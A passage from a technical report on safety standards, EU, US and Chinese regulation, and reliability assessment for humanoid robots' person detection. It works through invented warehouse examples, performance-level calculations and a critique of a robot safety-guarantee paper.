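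| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | In force, with a revision at final draft in June 2026 | The 2024 draft has clauses on object sensing and autonomous decisions | The 2014 edition treats stability much as wheelchair standards do |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026 | Not settled | Excludes homes, shops and other public places |
| ANSI/RIA R15.08-1 (US) | Industrial mobile robots | Published in 2020 | Requirements for navigation and control | Considers tipping only from a badly placed load |
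| ANSI/A3 TR R15.108 (US) | Legged and balancing mobile robots | Guidance, not mandatory | A method for analysing hazards | Cannot oblige anyone to meet a limit |

ISO 10218 is the standard that manufacturers of factory humanoids are most likely to cite. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) explains that the 2025 edition makes the requirements for safety functions explicit and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share space with people. A reader's comment below the article quotes the new definition of an industrial robot as a programmable manipulator that may be "fixed in place or fixed to a mobile platform". On that reading, the standard can cover a humanoid's arms but not the hazards of its walking. The comment is not an official interpretation, but it agrees with ISO's *Robotics — Part 1*, the proposal that led to ISO 25785-1,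 which states that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility.

Dividing the robot this way leaves out how its parts affect each other. When a humanoid reaches for a heavy tote, moving its arms shifts its balance, and a stop that is safe for an arm bolted to the floor may make the whole robot fall. A certificate for the arms therefore does not cover what happens when the person detector triggers a stop during a lift.

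According to Robot Today, the 2025 edition also replaced the idea of a "collaborative robot" with a "collaborative application". Hardware alone no longer makes a robot collaborative, because safety also depends on the task, the layout and the people nearby. An assessment of a robot's perception in a bright assembly hall therefore does not carry over to a dim warehouse, even if the robot and its software are identical. The United States adopted the text in October 2025 as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, with additions of its own.

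ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks, which do similar work to a humanoid that carries boxes, but according to the ISO proposal, the standard excludes robots with actively controlled stability. A truck can cut its drive and brake when its sensors detect a person, but a two-legged robot may need another step before it can stand still, and that step could take it closer to the person.

The scope of ISO 13482 is easier to misread. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) names three types: mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and person carriers. A home humanoid best fits the first type. The revision widens the title to "service robots" and adds commercial uses, but drops person carriers. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue entry for the final draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, still showed it at the start of the approval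 stage, which it had reached on 24 July 2025. The 2014 edition was still in force.

Two other drafts may change these boundaries. ISO is preparing a standard for industrial mobile robots that stay upright without active balancing. The standard excludes driverless trucks and balancing robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* describes a working draft, ISO 25874, of requirements common to service and industrial robots. That draft could eventually reduce the difference between the rules for the stockroom and those for the shop floor.

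In the United States, TR R15.108 is meant to help until ISO 25785-1 is ready. Robot Today describes it as a technical report that sets out how to analyse the hazards of two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots, including falls. Robot Today also recommends it to manufacturers seeking CE marking, the mark that declares conformity with EU law. The method may be useful to them, but following a US technical report does not by itself establish conformity in Europe.

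### The IEEE study group's findings

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes standards, set up a study group to find the gaps in these documents. The group had over 60 members and worked for more than a year, according to *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025). Its report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), treats balance as the main obstacle to using humanoids near people, but several of its findings directly concern perception.

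In the report's review of robot safety standards, nearly all assume a fixed or naturally stable base. R15.08-1 was the only safety standard in the review that did not exclude legged robots, and the only tipping it covers is the kind caused by a heavy or badly held load. ISO/TR 4448-1, a technical report on robots on pavements and in other public areas, includes legged machines. It introduces a "shy distance", the minimum gap that a robot should try to keep from untrained, inattentive bystanders. Standards for mobile robots at work instead base the gap on speeds and stopping times.

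A larger problem is how standards measure reliability. ISO 10218 requires the safety functions for the most serious risks to reach performance level d, a grade based on the hourly rate of dangerous failures. Prather and Keller accept this for relatively simple functions. They argue that it works poorly when the outcome depends on the scene, because the failure rate leaves out performance insufficiencies. The report recommends analysing these as well, as the car industry does under ISO 21448.

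The report's most useful finding for an assessor is that current requirements for robots to identify people nearby are "not even close to defining a target success rate". A manufacturer can therefore meet a standard's wording and still choose its own acceptable rate of missed detections. The assessor has to ask what rate the manufacturer chose, for which people and in which conditions, and how it justified the choice.

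Prather and Keller also warn against picking convenient clauses from several standards. A manufacturer might be tempted, for example, to borrow the limits on force and pressure for robots that work beside people. Experts developed those limits for single arms and planned contact with a co-worker, and their effects on contact with a whole humanoid are unknown. A manufacturer that uses them to excuse a robot's failure to detect a bystander is applying them to a situation they do not cover.

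The study group wants future standards to include validation criteria for sensing, as well as tests of whether the robot completes a task. The working group drafting ISO 25785-1 may not go that far. Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means. The two aims are compatible if the standard sets a maximum rate of missed detections without prescribing a sensor. If it sets only a general goal such as "detect persons reliably", the gap the study group identified will remain.

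The report is an expert review and does not measure how often any humanoid fails to detect people. Readers can easily check its claims about the wording of standards against the documents, so those claims deserve more confidence than its predictions about what new standards will achieve.

### The dispute over robots in the home

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, argues that the revised ISO 13482 avoids the hardest problem in homes. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he writes that people and robots change each other's behaviour. For example, a resident may step back as the robot approaches, which changes what its cameras capture and where it goes next. A test in which people follow a fixed path would not include this interaction.

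Lee accepts that the standard and its guidance recognise hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions. He objects that they set no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise from the relationship between person and robot. In the article's introduction he claims more broadly that the update sets no limits or test methods at all.

The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has verification sections for most hazards, including autonomous decisions, and a mandatory annex on how well safety functions must perform. A companion report, ISO/TR 23482-1, describes safety tests for the robots covered by ISO 13482. ISO standards are enforced only through the laws and contracts that refer to them.

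Lee's narrower point is better supported. ISO/TR 23482-1 lets manufacturers choose tests and settings based on their own risk assessments, including tests that are not in the report. Two manufacturers could test similar home robots, one with healthy adults in daylight and the other with frail residents in a dim hallway, and both could say they followed the report. An assessor should check whether the chosen tests suit the people who will live with the robot.

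He also asks whose movements count as normal, and argues that the working groups do not systematically include the older adults for whom many care robots are intended. The 2024 draft recognises part of the problem. Where it refers to standard figures for how fast people approach a machine, a footnote requires users to consider whether the figures suit elderly people and children, but it does not supply figures for these groups at that point. The committee does not appear to have published a reply to Lee.

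Lee rejects tighter operating conditions as a solution, because a robot that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults is not really a domestic humanoid. This is a fair objection to selling such a robot for any home, but a manufacturer could still start with a narrower use, such as night-time cleaning in a locked kitchen, and widen that use as the evidence grows.

### Learned models in a safety function

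Traditional safety standards rely on engineers specifying what software must do and checking that it does it. Engineers cannot fully do this for a person detector built with machine learning. They can test how often it finds people in a set of images, but reviewing its code line by line will not explain why it missed someone.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published guidance on AI that can affect safety functions in ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, *Functional safety and AI systems*. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements that a product could pass or fail. It classifies uses of AI by how much they can affect a safety function, and the technology by whether existing methods can show that it is safe enough.

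| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system and able to make its decisions automatically | A learned person detector that triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A learned check that reports a dirty lens to maintenance staff |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while developing the safety system | A tool that proposes test scenes |
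| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A task planner that decides how often the robot enters a crowded aisle |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A speech model on a separate computer |

The report then divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology using existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that together provide the necessary evidence. No such set of methods is known for Class III. A large learned person detector is unlikely to belong in Class I. The manufacturer and assessor will usually argue about whether the additional tests, monitoring and backup sensors are enough to justify putting it in Class II.

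These levels give a manufacturer a strong reason to keep the learned model out of the safety function. If a separate laser scanner and simple stop logic protect people, the learned detector can be classified as C or D instead of A1. The assessor then has to check that the separation is real. If the learned model can switch off the scanner's protective zone or change its size, it can still affect safety.

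ISO/IEC TS 22440 is the planned successor to TR 5469. Its parts cover requirements, guidance and examples of use. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements, but it needs less agreement than a full international standard. A manufacturer that cites TS 22440 should give the part, date and stage of the text it used, and the assessor should compare these with ISO's current catalogue.

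ZDNet Korea reports that ISO's robotics committee has created a working group on datasets for humanoid robots, which Franklin expects to discuss data criteria for safety and reliability. Such criteria could eventually give assessors a common way to check whether the training data included people who kneel, use wheelchairs or wear protective suits. Nothing from the group is available to apply yet.

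### European Union law

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. It covers humanoids sold for homes and workplaces, unless another EU law covers the product instead. For most machines, the manufacturer may assess its own product and then attach the CE mark.

Annex I of the Regulation removes that choice for some products. An independent organisation (a notified body) must assess safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Machinery with such a system built in also needs outside assessment, but only of that system. A humanoid whose stop function depends on a learned person detector is an obvious candidate for this assessment.

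The term "self-evolving" can be read in more than one way. Most detectors stop learning before delivery, so a manufacturer could claim that its detector no longer evolves. The rule could also be read to cover behaviour that came from machine learning, even if the model is now fixed. Distribution shift affects fixed detectors too, so the safety problem is much the same whether or not the detector is still learning. If a manufacturer skips the outside assessment because its detector is fixed, the assessor should ask for its reasoning in writing and check it against the European Commission's guidance.

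| Design of the humanoid | Probable result under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|
| A learned detector triggers the protective stop | Outside assessment, unless the manufacturer can show that the detector is not "self-evolving" |
| A laser scanner with fixed logic triggers the stop, and a learned detector only helps plan the route | No outside assessment on this ground, if the two are truly separate |
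| A vision-language-action model controls the arms, and nothing else stops them near people | Outside assessment if the model ensures safety, and otherwise the manufacturer must show what does |

The Regulation also sets requirements that affect perception and apply whoever performs the assessment. Autonomous mobile machinery must work in an enclosed, protected zone or have devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. Software-based safety systems with self-evolving behaviour must allow data on their safety decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer or operator must keep the data for a year. This would provide some of the records missing from the humanoid incidents of 2026. However, the data serve to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so an injured person or a private assessor may still need a contract or a court order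 to get them.

A manufacturer usually shows that it meets the Regulation by following harmonised standards, which create a legal presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal cites them. *Robotics*, from the German standards institute DIN, records that the project for the European version of ISO 25785-1 began on 9 January 2026. The Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026), lists it under the Machinery Regulation but does not mark it as harmonised. If it is published in May 2028, the Regulation will have applied to walking robots for about 16 months without a dedicated standard. During that time, each manufacturer will have to use its risk assessment to argue that its robot conforms, which makes careful outside review more important.

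The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. A person detector fits the Act's product safety rule better than Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. Under the product safety rule in the original 2024 text, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under a listed law, such as the machinery law, and that law requires outside assessment of the product. Robot Today expects humanoids to qualify under Annex III, but that is doubtful for a person detector because the employment entry concerns matters such as recruiting staff, allocating tasks and monitoring performance, not stopping before hitting a worker.

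Several duties for high-risk systems are directly relevant to distribution shift. Training and test data must take account of the geographical, contextual and behavioural setting in which the provider intends the system to be used. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions and design it to cope with errors. Under these rules, the provider of a care-home robot would find it difficult to defend a file containing only street images.

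The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed the dates for the high-risk duties. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so a learned safety component would normally follow the later date. Guides written before the change, including Robot Today's, still give August 2027 for products.

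How the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation apply together depends on which section of Annex I lists machinery in the amended AI Act. The 2024 text listed it in Section A, where the high-risk duties apply directly and a single assessment can cover both laws. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of these duties apply only after the EU writes them into the product's own legislation. An assessor should check the current consolidated text before telling a manufacturer which AI Act documents to prepare. In either case, the outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation begins in January 2027, well before the high-risk duties apply.

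### US workplace law

The United States has no federal approval process that a humanoid must pass before it enters a workplace, and no federal workplace safety regulation specifically for robots. The main obligation falls on employers. Under the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, they must keep the workplace free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. General regulations on machine guarding and isolating energy during maintenance also apply.

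Voluntary standards can matter in such a case, because OSHA must show that the hazard was recognised and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. R15.06 and TR R15.108 could help to show both. An employer that deploys a walking robot without considering falls would struggle to claim that the industry was unaware of the risk. Evidence about missed detections is harder to use this way, because none of these documents sets a rate that the employer should have demanded.

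This arrangement gives the employer a reason to ask for perception data before buying. The manufacturer may have tested the detector only in its own laboratory, while the employer knows that the night shift works under half the lights and that cleaners kneel between the racks. If neither compares the test conditions with those in the workplace, the robot can enter service without anyone having assessed it in the conditions where it is most likely to miss someone.

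The Act protects employees, so if a humanoid injures a customer in a shop or a child at home, the claim will usually depend on consumer product rules, state law and product liability. Some states run their own workplace safety programmes, so an assessor should also check the rules of the state where the robot will work.

### China's standards system and robot identifiers

China presented a national standards system for humanoid robots and other AI-controlled machines on 28 February 2026. More than 120 research institutions, companies and users helped develop it under a committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to Robot Today, the system has six parts: common terms, intelligent computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. The computing part covers vision-language-action models and their training data, a subject ISO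 10218 does not address.

Robot Today calls this a complete national standard that has overtaken ISO's work, but a later announcement suggests that this is an overstatement. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) reports that the same ministry has drafted a guideline, open for comment until 23 September. Many of the standards it covers would still have to be written. China has a broad plan for humanoid standards, but an assessor needs the number, date and text of an individual standard before accepting that a robot complies with it.

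The system also grades a robot's intelligence from level 1 to level 5, and the grade applies wherever the robot is used. Under US practice and ISO 10218, assessors evaluate the robot together with its task and workplace. The Chinese approach makes products easier to compare, but a general grade is weak evidence of how well a robot detects people in a particular place. The August draft partly accounts for this by proposing requirements for how well humanoids adapt to industrial environments, and Xinhua notes that reflections and dust can disrupt perception there.

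Xinhua reports that the Chinese government launched a programme in June 2026 that aims to have humanoids in regular use in representative settings, and the capacity to deploy about 10,000 units, by the end of the year. Oitzman argued in 2025 that companies could not safely use humanoids in close collaboration with people until the new standards were complete. Assessors in China may therefore have to use draft standards to judge many robots that are already at work.

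The draft guideline also proposes standard rules for giving humanoids unique identifiers. A registration scheme for individual robots would need such rules, since two robots of the same model may run different software. Xinhua's report does not mention any duty to link an identifier to incidents, repairs or software versions. With those links, investigators could find out which version of the person detector a robot was running when it hit someone, and which other robots still use that version.

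## Describing the operating conditions and setting the reliability needed

No published robot standard sets a maximum rate of missed detections, so the assessor has to judge whether the manufacturer's own rate is low enough for the conditions of use. Setting a rate therefore comes last, after describing the operating conditions and then working out how a detection error could injure someone. The example from here on is a humanoid that carries boxes along a warehouse aisle shared with people.

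### Writing down the operating conditions

Risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine risks, begins by defining the machine's limits. The university course text *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) groups these into limits on use, location and time, plus others such as materials, cleaning, temperature and dust. The limits have to cover foreseeable misuse and people who do not operate the machine. The entries below are invented, but an assessor should expect about this much detail.

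| Condition | Included | Excluded | What enforces the exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Adult staff, including cleaners and agency workers on their first shift | Visitors and children | Locked doors with badge readers |
| Postures | Standing, walking, bending, crouching, kneeling, lying after a fall | None | Not applicable |
| Clothing | Work clothes of any colour, hooded jackets, high-visibility vests | Full protective suits | The supervisor removes the robot before a clean-up team enters |
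| Lighting | 100 to 500 lux, including half lighting at night and low sun through the loading door | Below 100 lux | A light sensor separate from the cameras |
| Obstructions | People partly hidden by racks, trolleys or the robot's own box | Pallets left in the walkway | Staff check the aisle at the start of each shift |
| Speeds | Robot up to 0.8 m/s, people up to 2 m/s | Forklifts | Fixed barriers at both ends |
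| Loads | Closed boxes up to 10 kg and 40 cm high | Heavier or taller boxes | A scale and height gauge at the pick-up point |
| Time | 16 hours a day, with a service every 500 hours | Work after a missed service | A software lock |

The manufacturer cannot exclude any posture, because no rule can stop a worker from collapsing in the aisle. Excluding pallets is also hard to justify, since someone could leave one in the walkway ten minutes after the check. An assessor should treat pallets as included unless the manufacturer finds a better way to keep them out.

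*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a vehicle whose safety claim is limited to defined conditions must also avoid operating outside them, and must respond safely if an unforeseen event forces it out at short notice. In the warehouse, a power cut could leave the robot in the dark halfway along the aisle with a box in its arms. The light sensor would detect the change, but the robot would still have to reach a safe state without a usable camera image.

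Time limits matter because machines wear. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a paper-cutting guillotine whose worn parts can take longer to stop, so the control system has to detect the overrun and stop the machine. A humanoid's joints also wear, and its lenses get scratched. Stopping distances and miss rates measured on a new robot may therefore be lower than those of the same robot just before a service.

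### From a detection error to an injury

Lundteigen describes hazard identification as a workshop in which people who know the machine work through a checklist. The manufacturer has to repeat the assessment as the design changes. Each entry on perception should link a detection error to the movement that follows and the injury that could result.

ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems, then grades each hazard on three factors. Hauke and colleagues explain the choices:

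- Severity is S1 for a slight, normally reversible injury and S2 for a serious, normally irreversible injury or death.
- Exposure is F2 if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes. Otherwise it is F1, provided they spend no more than a twentieth of the operating time there.
- Avoidance is P1 if a person could escape under specific conditions and P2 if escape is scarcely possible.

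Someone comes close to the example robot about 20 times an hour, so exposure is F2 throughout. The rating is the same whether one worker approaches 20 times or 20 workers approach once each.

| Detection error | Movement | Possible injury | Grades | Performance level required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a worker kneeling with her back turned | The robot walks into her | Head injury against the rack | S2, F2, P2 | e |
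| The tracker drops a worker who passes behind a trolley | The robot speeds up as he comes out, though he can see it and has room to step back | Broken hip from a fall | S2, F2, P1 | d |
| The software places a standing worker too far away | The robot stops late and its box touches her, though she can step back | Bruise | S1, F2, P1 | b |
| The detector reports a person in a reflection from plastic wrap | The robot halts in mid-step and topples onto a worker beside it | Crushing | S2, F2, P2 | e |

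The protective stop has to meet the highest level required for any hazard it controls, which is level e because of the kneeling worker. The toppling hazard needs a separate safety function that keeps the robot upright while it stops. A manufacturer that relies on the level d in ISO 10218 should explain why the kneeling worker could escape or would suffer only a slight injury. Slower walking might reduce the injury to a bruise, which would lower the required level to c (S1, F2, P2), but a slow robot can still fall on her.

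The assessor should check that the manufacturer rated each hazard as if the safety function did not exist. A team that rates avoidance as P1 "because the robot will stop" is already relying on the safety function it is trying to specify.

Hauke and colleagues add that a manufacturer may lower the required level by one step if a hazardous event is improbable, for example because comparable machines have had only a few minor accidents. The public record of humanoid incidents is too short to support that argument.

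The car industry uses similar factors: severity, exposure and controllability, which is the chance that someone can prevent the harm. For hazards that arise without a fault, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) concentrates on severity and controllability. This is also a sensible precaution for the warehouse, where the team should keep the kneeling worker in the analysis even though people seldom kneel. How often they kneel belongs in the later calculation of risk.

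### Searching for triggering conditions

The hazard table lists errors but not the scenes that cause them. ISO 21448 provides a method for finding those scenes. ISO (2022) limits the standard to series-production road vehicles, so a humanoid manufacturer can use the method but cannot claim that the standard covers its robot. ISO is reviewing the current 2022 edition, so an assessor should check which edition a manufacturer used.

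The standard covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It classes both performance insufficiencies and insufficiencies of specification as "functional insufficiencies". If the specification for the warehouse robot leaves out kneeling people, the omission is an insufficiency of specification, and the manufacturer has to add the missing requirement before it can judge the detector.

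A triggering condition is usually a combination of circumstances. In *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the triggering condition for a missed object includes the object itself and anything else that contributes to the miss, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. For example, a detector might find a kneeling worker under full lighting and a standing worker in a dark jacket under half lighting, but miss a kneeling worker in a dark jacket under half lighting. Four postures, three kinds of clothing, three light levels and four degrees of obstruction give 144 combinations, and varying one factor at a time would leave most of them untested.

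The same perception weakness can be harmless in one scene and dangerous in another. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control system whose radar has too narrow a view for bends. The system works as intended until there is a slower vehicle ahead on a curved road. A humanoid with forward-facing cameras could have the same problem when it turns into an aisle and a worker is standing just inside the corner.

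*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) sets out four steps in order: define the operating conditions, identify triggering conditions, build scenarios from them, and turn the scenarios into concrete tests. For the warehouse robot, the full process could run as follows.

1. The manufacturer describes what the robot should do and sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of injuries per hour of work.
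2. Engineers look for weaknesses in the sensors, the planning software and the motors, and for circumstances in the aisle that would expose them. They also consider foreseeable misuse, such as staff waving the robot on with a box.
3. They decide whether the robot's response to each triggering condition is acceptable. If it isn't, they change the robot, restrict its use or hand control to a person, and then repeat the analysis.
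4. They test the known scenarios and look for unknown ones.
5. After release, the manufacturer monitors the robot in use. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that ISO 21448 requires a defined process for this.

Step 4 depends on the standard's division of scenarios into four groups.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Standing worker in a bright vest under full lighting; the robot stops | Kneeling worker in a dark jacket under half lighting; the detector misses him |
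| Unknown | Staff get new uniforms that nobody tested, and the detector copes | A combination that nobody has thought of or tested, and in which the detector fails |

The last cell can't have a specific example, because any scenario someone can describe is already known. Engineers can address known hazardous scenarios one at a time. For unknown ones, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the manufacturer has to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. In the warehouse, this means many hours of supervised work in the real aisle while people do their normal jobs, rather than more repeats of scenes the engineers chose.

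The same work warns that triggering conditions and scenarios are generally not independent. Suppose that 1% of encounters involve someone kneeling and 20% take place under half lighting. If the two were independent, they would occur together in 0.2% of encounters. But if cleaners do most of the kneeling and work at night, the true figure could be close to 1%, nearly five times as high.

A manufacturer can also shrink the hazardous groups by making the robot stop more often. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which describes an earlier version of the standard, says the aim is to reduce unsafe scenarios while keeping the system reasonably available. A warehouse robot that stops at every shadow would not be available enough to meet that aim.

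### What a performance level counts

Each performance level required by the hazard table corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates per hour. Hauke and colleagues, explaining the 2015 edition of ISO 13849, and Lundteigen, following the 2023 edition, give the same ranges.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours per failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
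| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 333,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 to 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |

A robot that works 16 hours a day would take about 171 years to reach a million hours. A fleet of 100 would take less than two years, so a rate that seems negligible for one robot may still matter to the company that sells it.

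The required reliability level applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the parts that stop the movement. A certificate for a laser scanner therefore covers only part of the protective stop. Manufacturers can usually leave the motors out of the calculation if cutting their power removes the hazard. Hauke and colleagues point out that this does not hold where an outside force acts, such as gravity on a vertical axis that could drop. Gravity also acts on a walking humanoid, so the parts that keep it upright during a stop belong in the assessment.

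The dangerous failure rate measures how often the control system fails dangerously, such as when a relay sticks closed or a memory fault goes uncaught by self-tests. A performance insufficiency involves no such failure, so the robot could fail to detect every kneeling worker in the warehouse and the rate would not change.

ISO 13849 also covers systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification or design, or from using a product in the wrong environment. It handles them through a list of good practices and does not include them in the hourly failure rate. If a designer neglects the fundamentals, Hauke and colleagues write, "even the most favourable figures for the probability of failure are of no benefit". A detector that misses kneeling people could count as a systematic failure, and ISO accepts that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. For cars,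 however, ISO keeps a separate standard for functional insufficiencies because its functional safety standard is based on the assumption that the intended function is already safe.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* makes the same point about cars, where a functional insufficiency can cause a hazard whatever the component's integrity rating. An assessor therefore needs both the protective stop's rate of dangerous failures and the rate at which the system misses people when nothing has failed.

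### From misses per frame to misses per encounter

Manufacturers often report the second figure per frame, but injuries happen during encounters, which can span several frames. In the warehouse example, an encounter starts when a person comes close enough that the robot may have to stop. The detector then has ten frames to detect that person before stopping becomes urgent.

Suppose the detector misses people in 5% of frames. If each miss were independent of the others, the chance of missing someone in all ten frames would be

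0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³.

If misses in successive frames were independent, the robot would miss someone completely about once in 500 billion hours at 20 encounters an hour, which is far better than level e requires. That figure is wrong because the misses are not independent, as Motro and Ghosh's example of the black car showed.

Now suppose that 1% of encounters involve a posture that the detector always misses. Ten frames are no better than one in those encounters, so the miss rate per encounter is

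0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (a negligible amount) ≈ 1%.

At 20 encounters an hour, that is 0.2 missed people an hour, or one every five hours. Both cases could have the same per-frame figure.

| How the misses are spread | Misses per frame | Misses per encounter | People missed at 20 encounters an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently over all frames | 5% | 10⁻¹³ | One in 500 billion hours |
| 1% of encounters always missed, 4% of frames missed in the rest | 5% | 1% | One every 5 hours |
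| 5% of encounters always missed, no misses in the rest | 5% | 5% | One every hour |

A per-frame figure therefore gives an assessor almost no information about risk unless the manufacturer also shows how the misses cluster. Even partial clustering matters. If the difficult posture causes a miss in 80% of frames instead of all of them, and the frames are otherwise independent, the detector misses the person in all ten frames about 11% of the time, which still results in one missed person about every 47 hours.

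Improving the detector's average performance hardly helps. In the second row, cutting misses among standing workers from 4% of frames to 1% leaves the rate per encounter at 1%. The manufacturer has to find the posture that causes the misses and train the detector on it, add a sensor that detects people in that posture, or keep the robot out of the aisle while people work at low shelves.

### Setting the rate for the warehouse robot

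Not every missed person gets hurt. The robot may be heading elsewhere, or the person may step aside. The expected number of injuries adds up over the different conditions, and each condition contributes

encounters per hour × share of encounters × miss rate × chance that a miss causes injury.

Suppose the manufacturer accepts one injury per million hours, a criterion invented for this example. The number equals the upper limit for level d, but that limit applies to failures of the control system rather than injuries. If one miss in 100 leads to injury, then at 20 encounters per hour the highest acceptable miss rate is 10⁻⁶ ÷ (20 × 0.01), or one in 200,000 encounters. The detector in the second row misses one in 100, which is 2,000 times the acceptable rate.

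Even this is too generous, because the people the detector misses are also the least able to protect themselves. A worker kneeling with her back to the robot cannot see it coming. If one miss in five injures her, the example robot would injure a kneeling worker about every 25 hours:

20 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.04 injuries an hour.

To meet the criterion for kneeling workers alone, the robot could miss no more than one kneeling worker in 40,000. At 0.2 kneeling encounters an hour, 40,000 encounters would take 200,000 hours. The manufacturer cannot wait for ordinary use to confirm the rate, so the evidence has to come from planned tests, and the number of trials they require is itself a problem. A camera and one learned detector are unlikely to reach such a rate on their own, which is a strong reason to add a separate safety channel.

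The assessor should ask for this calculation in writing, with a separate line for each difficult condition. A week of observation in the warehouse can provide the number of encounters and the share that involve kneeling. The chance of injury is harder to estimate, and a manufacturer without data should use a cautious figure.

### The CORE bound on safe travel

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with a formal guarantee. Its system, CORE, uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, to work out which areas a robot should avoid, such as the space around a wet-floor sign or a person. A second model finds those areas in the image, and the system uses depth readings to place them on a map. A controller then changes the robot's commands as little as possible to keep the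 robot out of those areas.

The guarantee depends on a detection probability, the chance that one new look reveals an unsafe area at a given distance. An area that is hard to detect now will probably be hard to detect a moment later, so Ravichandran and colleagues set aside a share of situations, γ, in which detection may fail altogether. For the rest, they use a lower detection probability than they measured.

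The proof tracks r, the distance to the nearest unsafe area that the robot has not detected, through the quantity

c / (r + ℓ),

where c and ℓ are positive constants. This quantity grows as the robot approaches the area and reaches c/ℓ on entry. The robot must take enough looks to keep the expected value at or below (δ − γ) × c/ℓ, where δ is the total accepted risk. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the quantity ever reaches c/ℓ during the trip to δ − γ. Adding back the situations set aside gives a total risk of at most δ.

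In the worked certificate, c is 1, ℓ is 0.1, δ is 10% and γ is zero. The quantity equals 10 when the robot enters an unsafe area, so its expected value must stay at or below 1. The vision-language model correctly identified unsafe areas 85% of the time, and Ravichandran and colleagues lowered this figure to 75%. At 0.35 m/s, a robot takes about 11 seconds to cover 4 m, enough time for three looks of about 3 seconds each. They conclude that at least 90% of trips will be safe. As a rough check, three independent looks that each miss 25% of the time would all miss 0.25³, or 1.6%, of the time.

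Several of the assumptions do not match other parts of the paper.

| Assumption | What the paper reports | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection is at least 75% in every situation, so γ is zero | The main text assigns a third of the accepted risk to γ, and the appendix admits that zero is not conservative | If detection always fails in 25% of situations, the guarantee drops to 75% of trips |
| A look takes about 3 seconds | The reasoning step alone averages 4.37 seconds | The robot gets two full looks, and both miss 6.3% of the time even if they are independent |
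| The robot can use three looks over 4 m | The system discards readings closer than 3 m or further than 7 m | An area first visible at 4 m leaves 1 m of useful travel, too short for one average look |
| The detection rate comes from the vision-language model | Most failures on the real robot came from later steps, such as placing the area wrongly | The 75% does not cover all the ways CORE can miss a hazard |

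The 3 m cut-off matters less for a fixed sign that the robot sees from 7 m away, because the robot has the full 4 m in which to use its readings. It is very serious for a worker who steps out from between two racks 2 m ahead. Movement makes the problem worse. If a worker walks towards the robot at 1.4 m/s, the two close a 4 m gap in 2.3 seconds, before the robot can complete a single 3-second look. Ravichandran and colleagues leave changing surroundings to future work.

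The measured 85% also comes from 100 images sampled from the paper's experiments. Distribution shift could lower this figure in another building, and the guarantee would then no longer hold.

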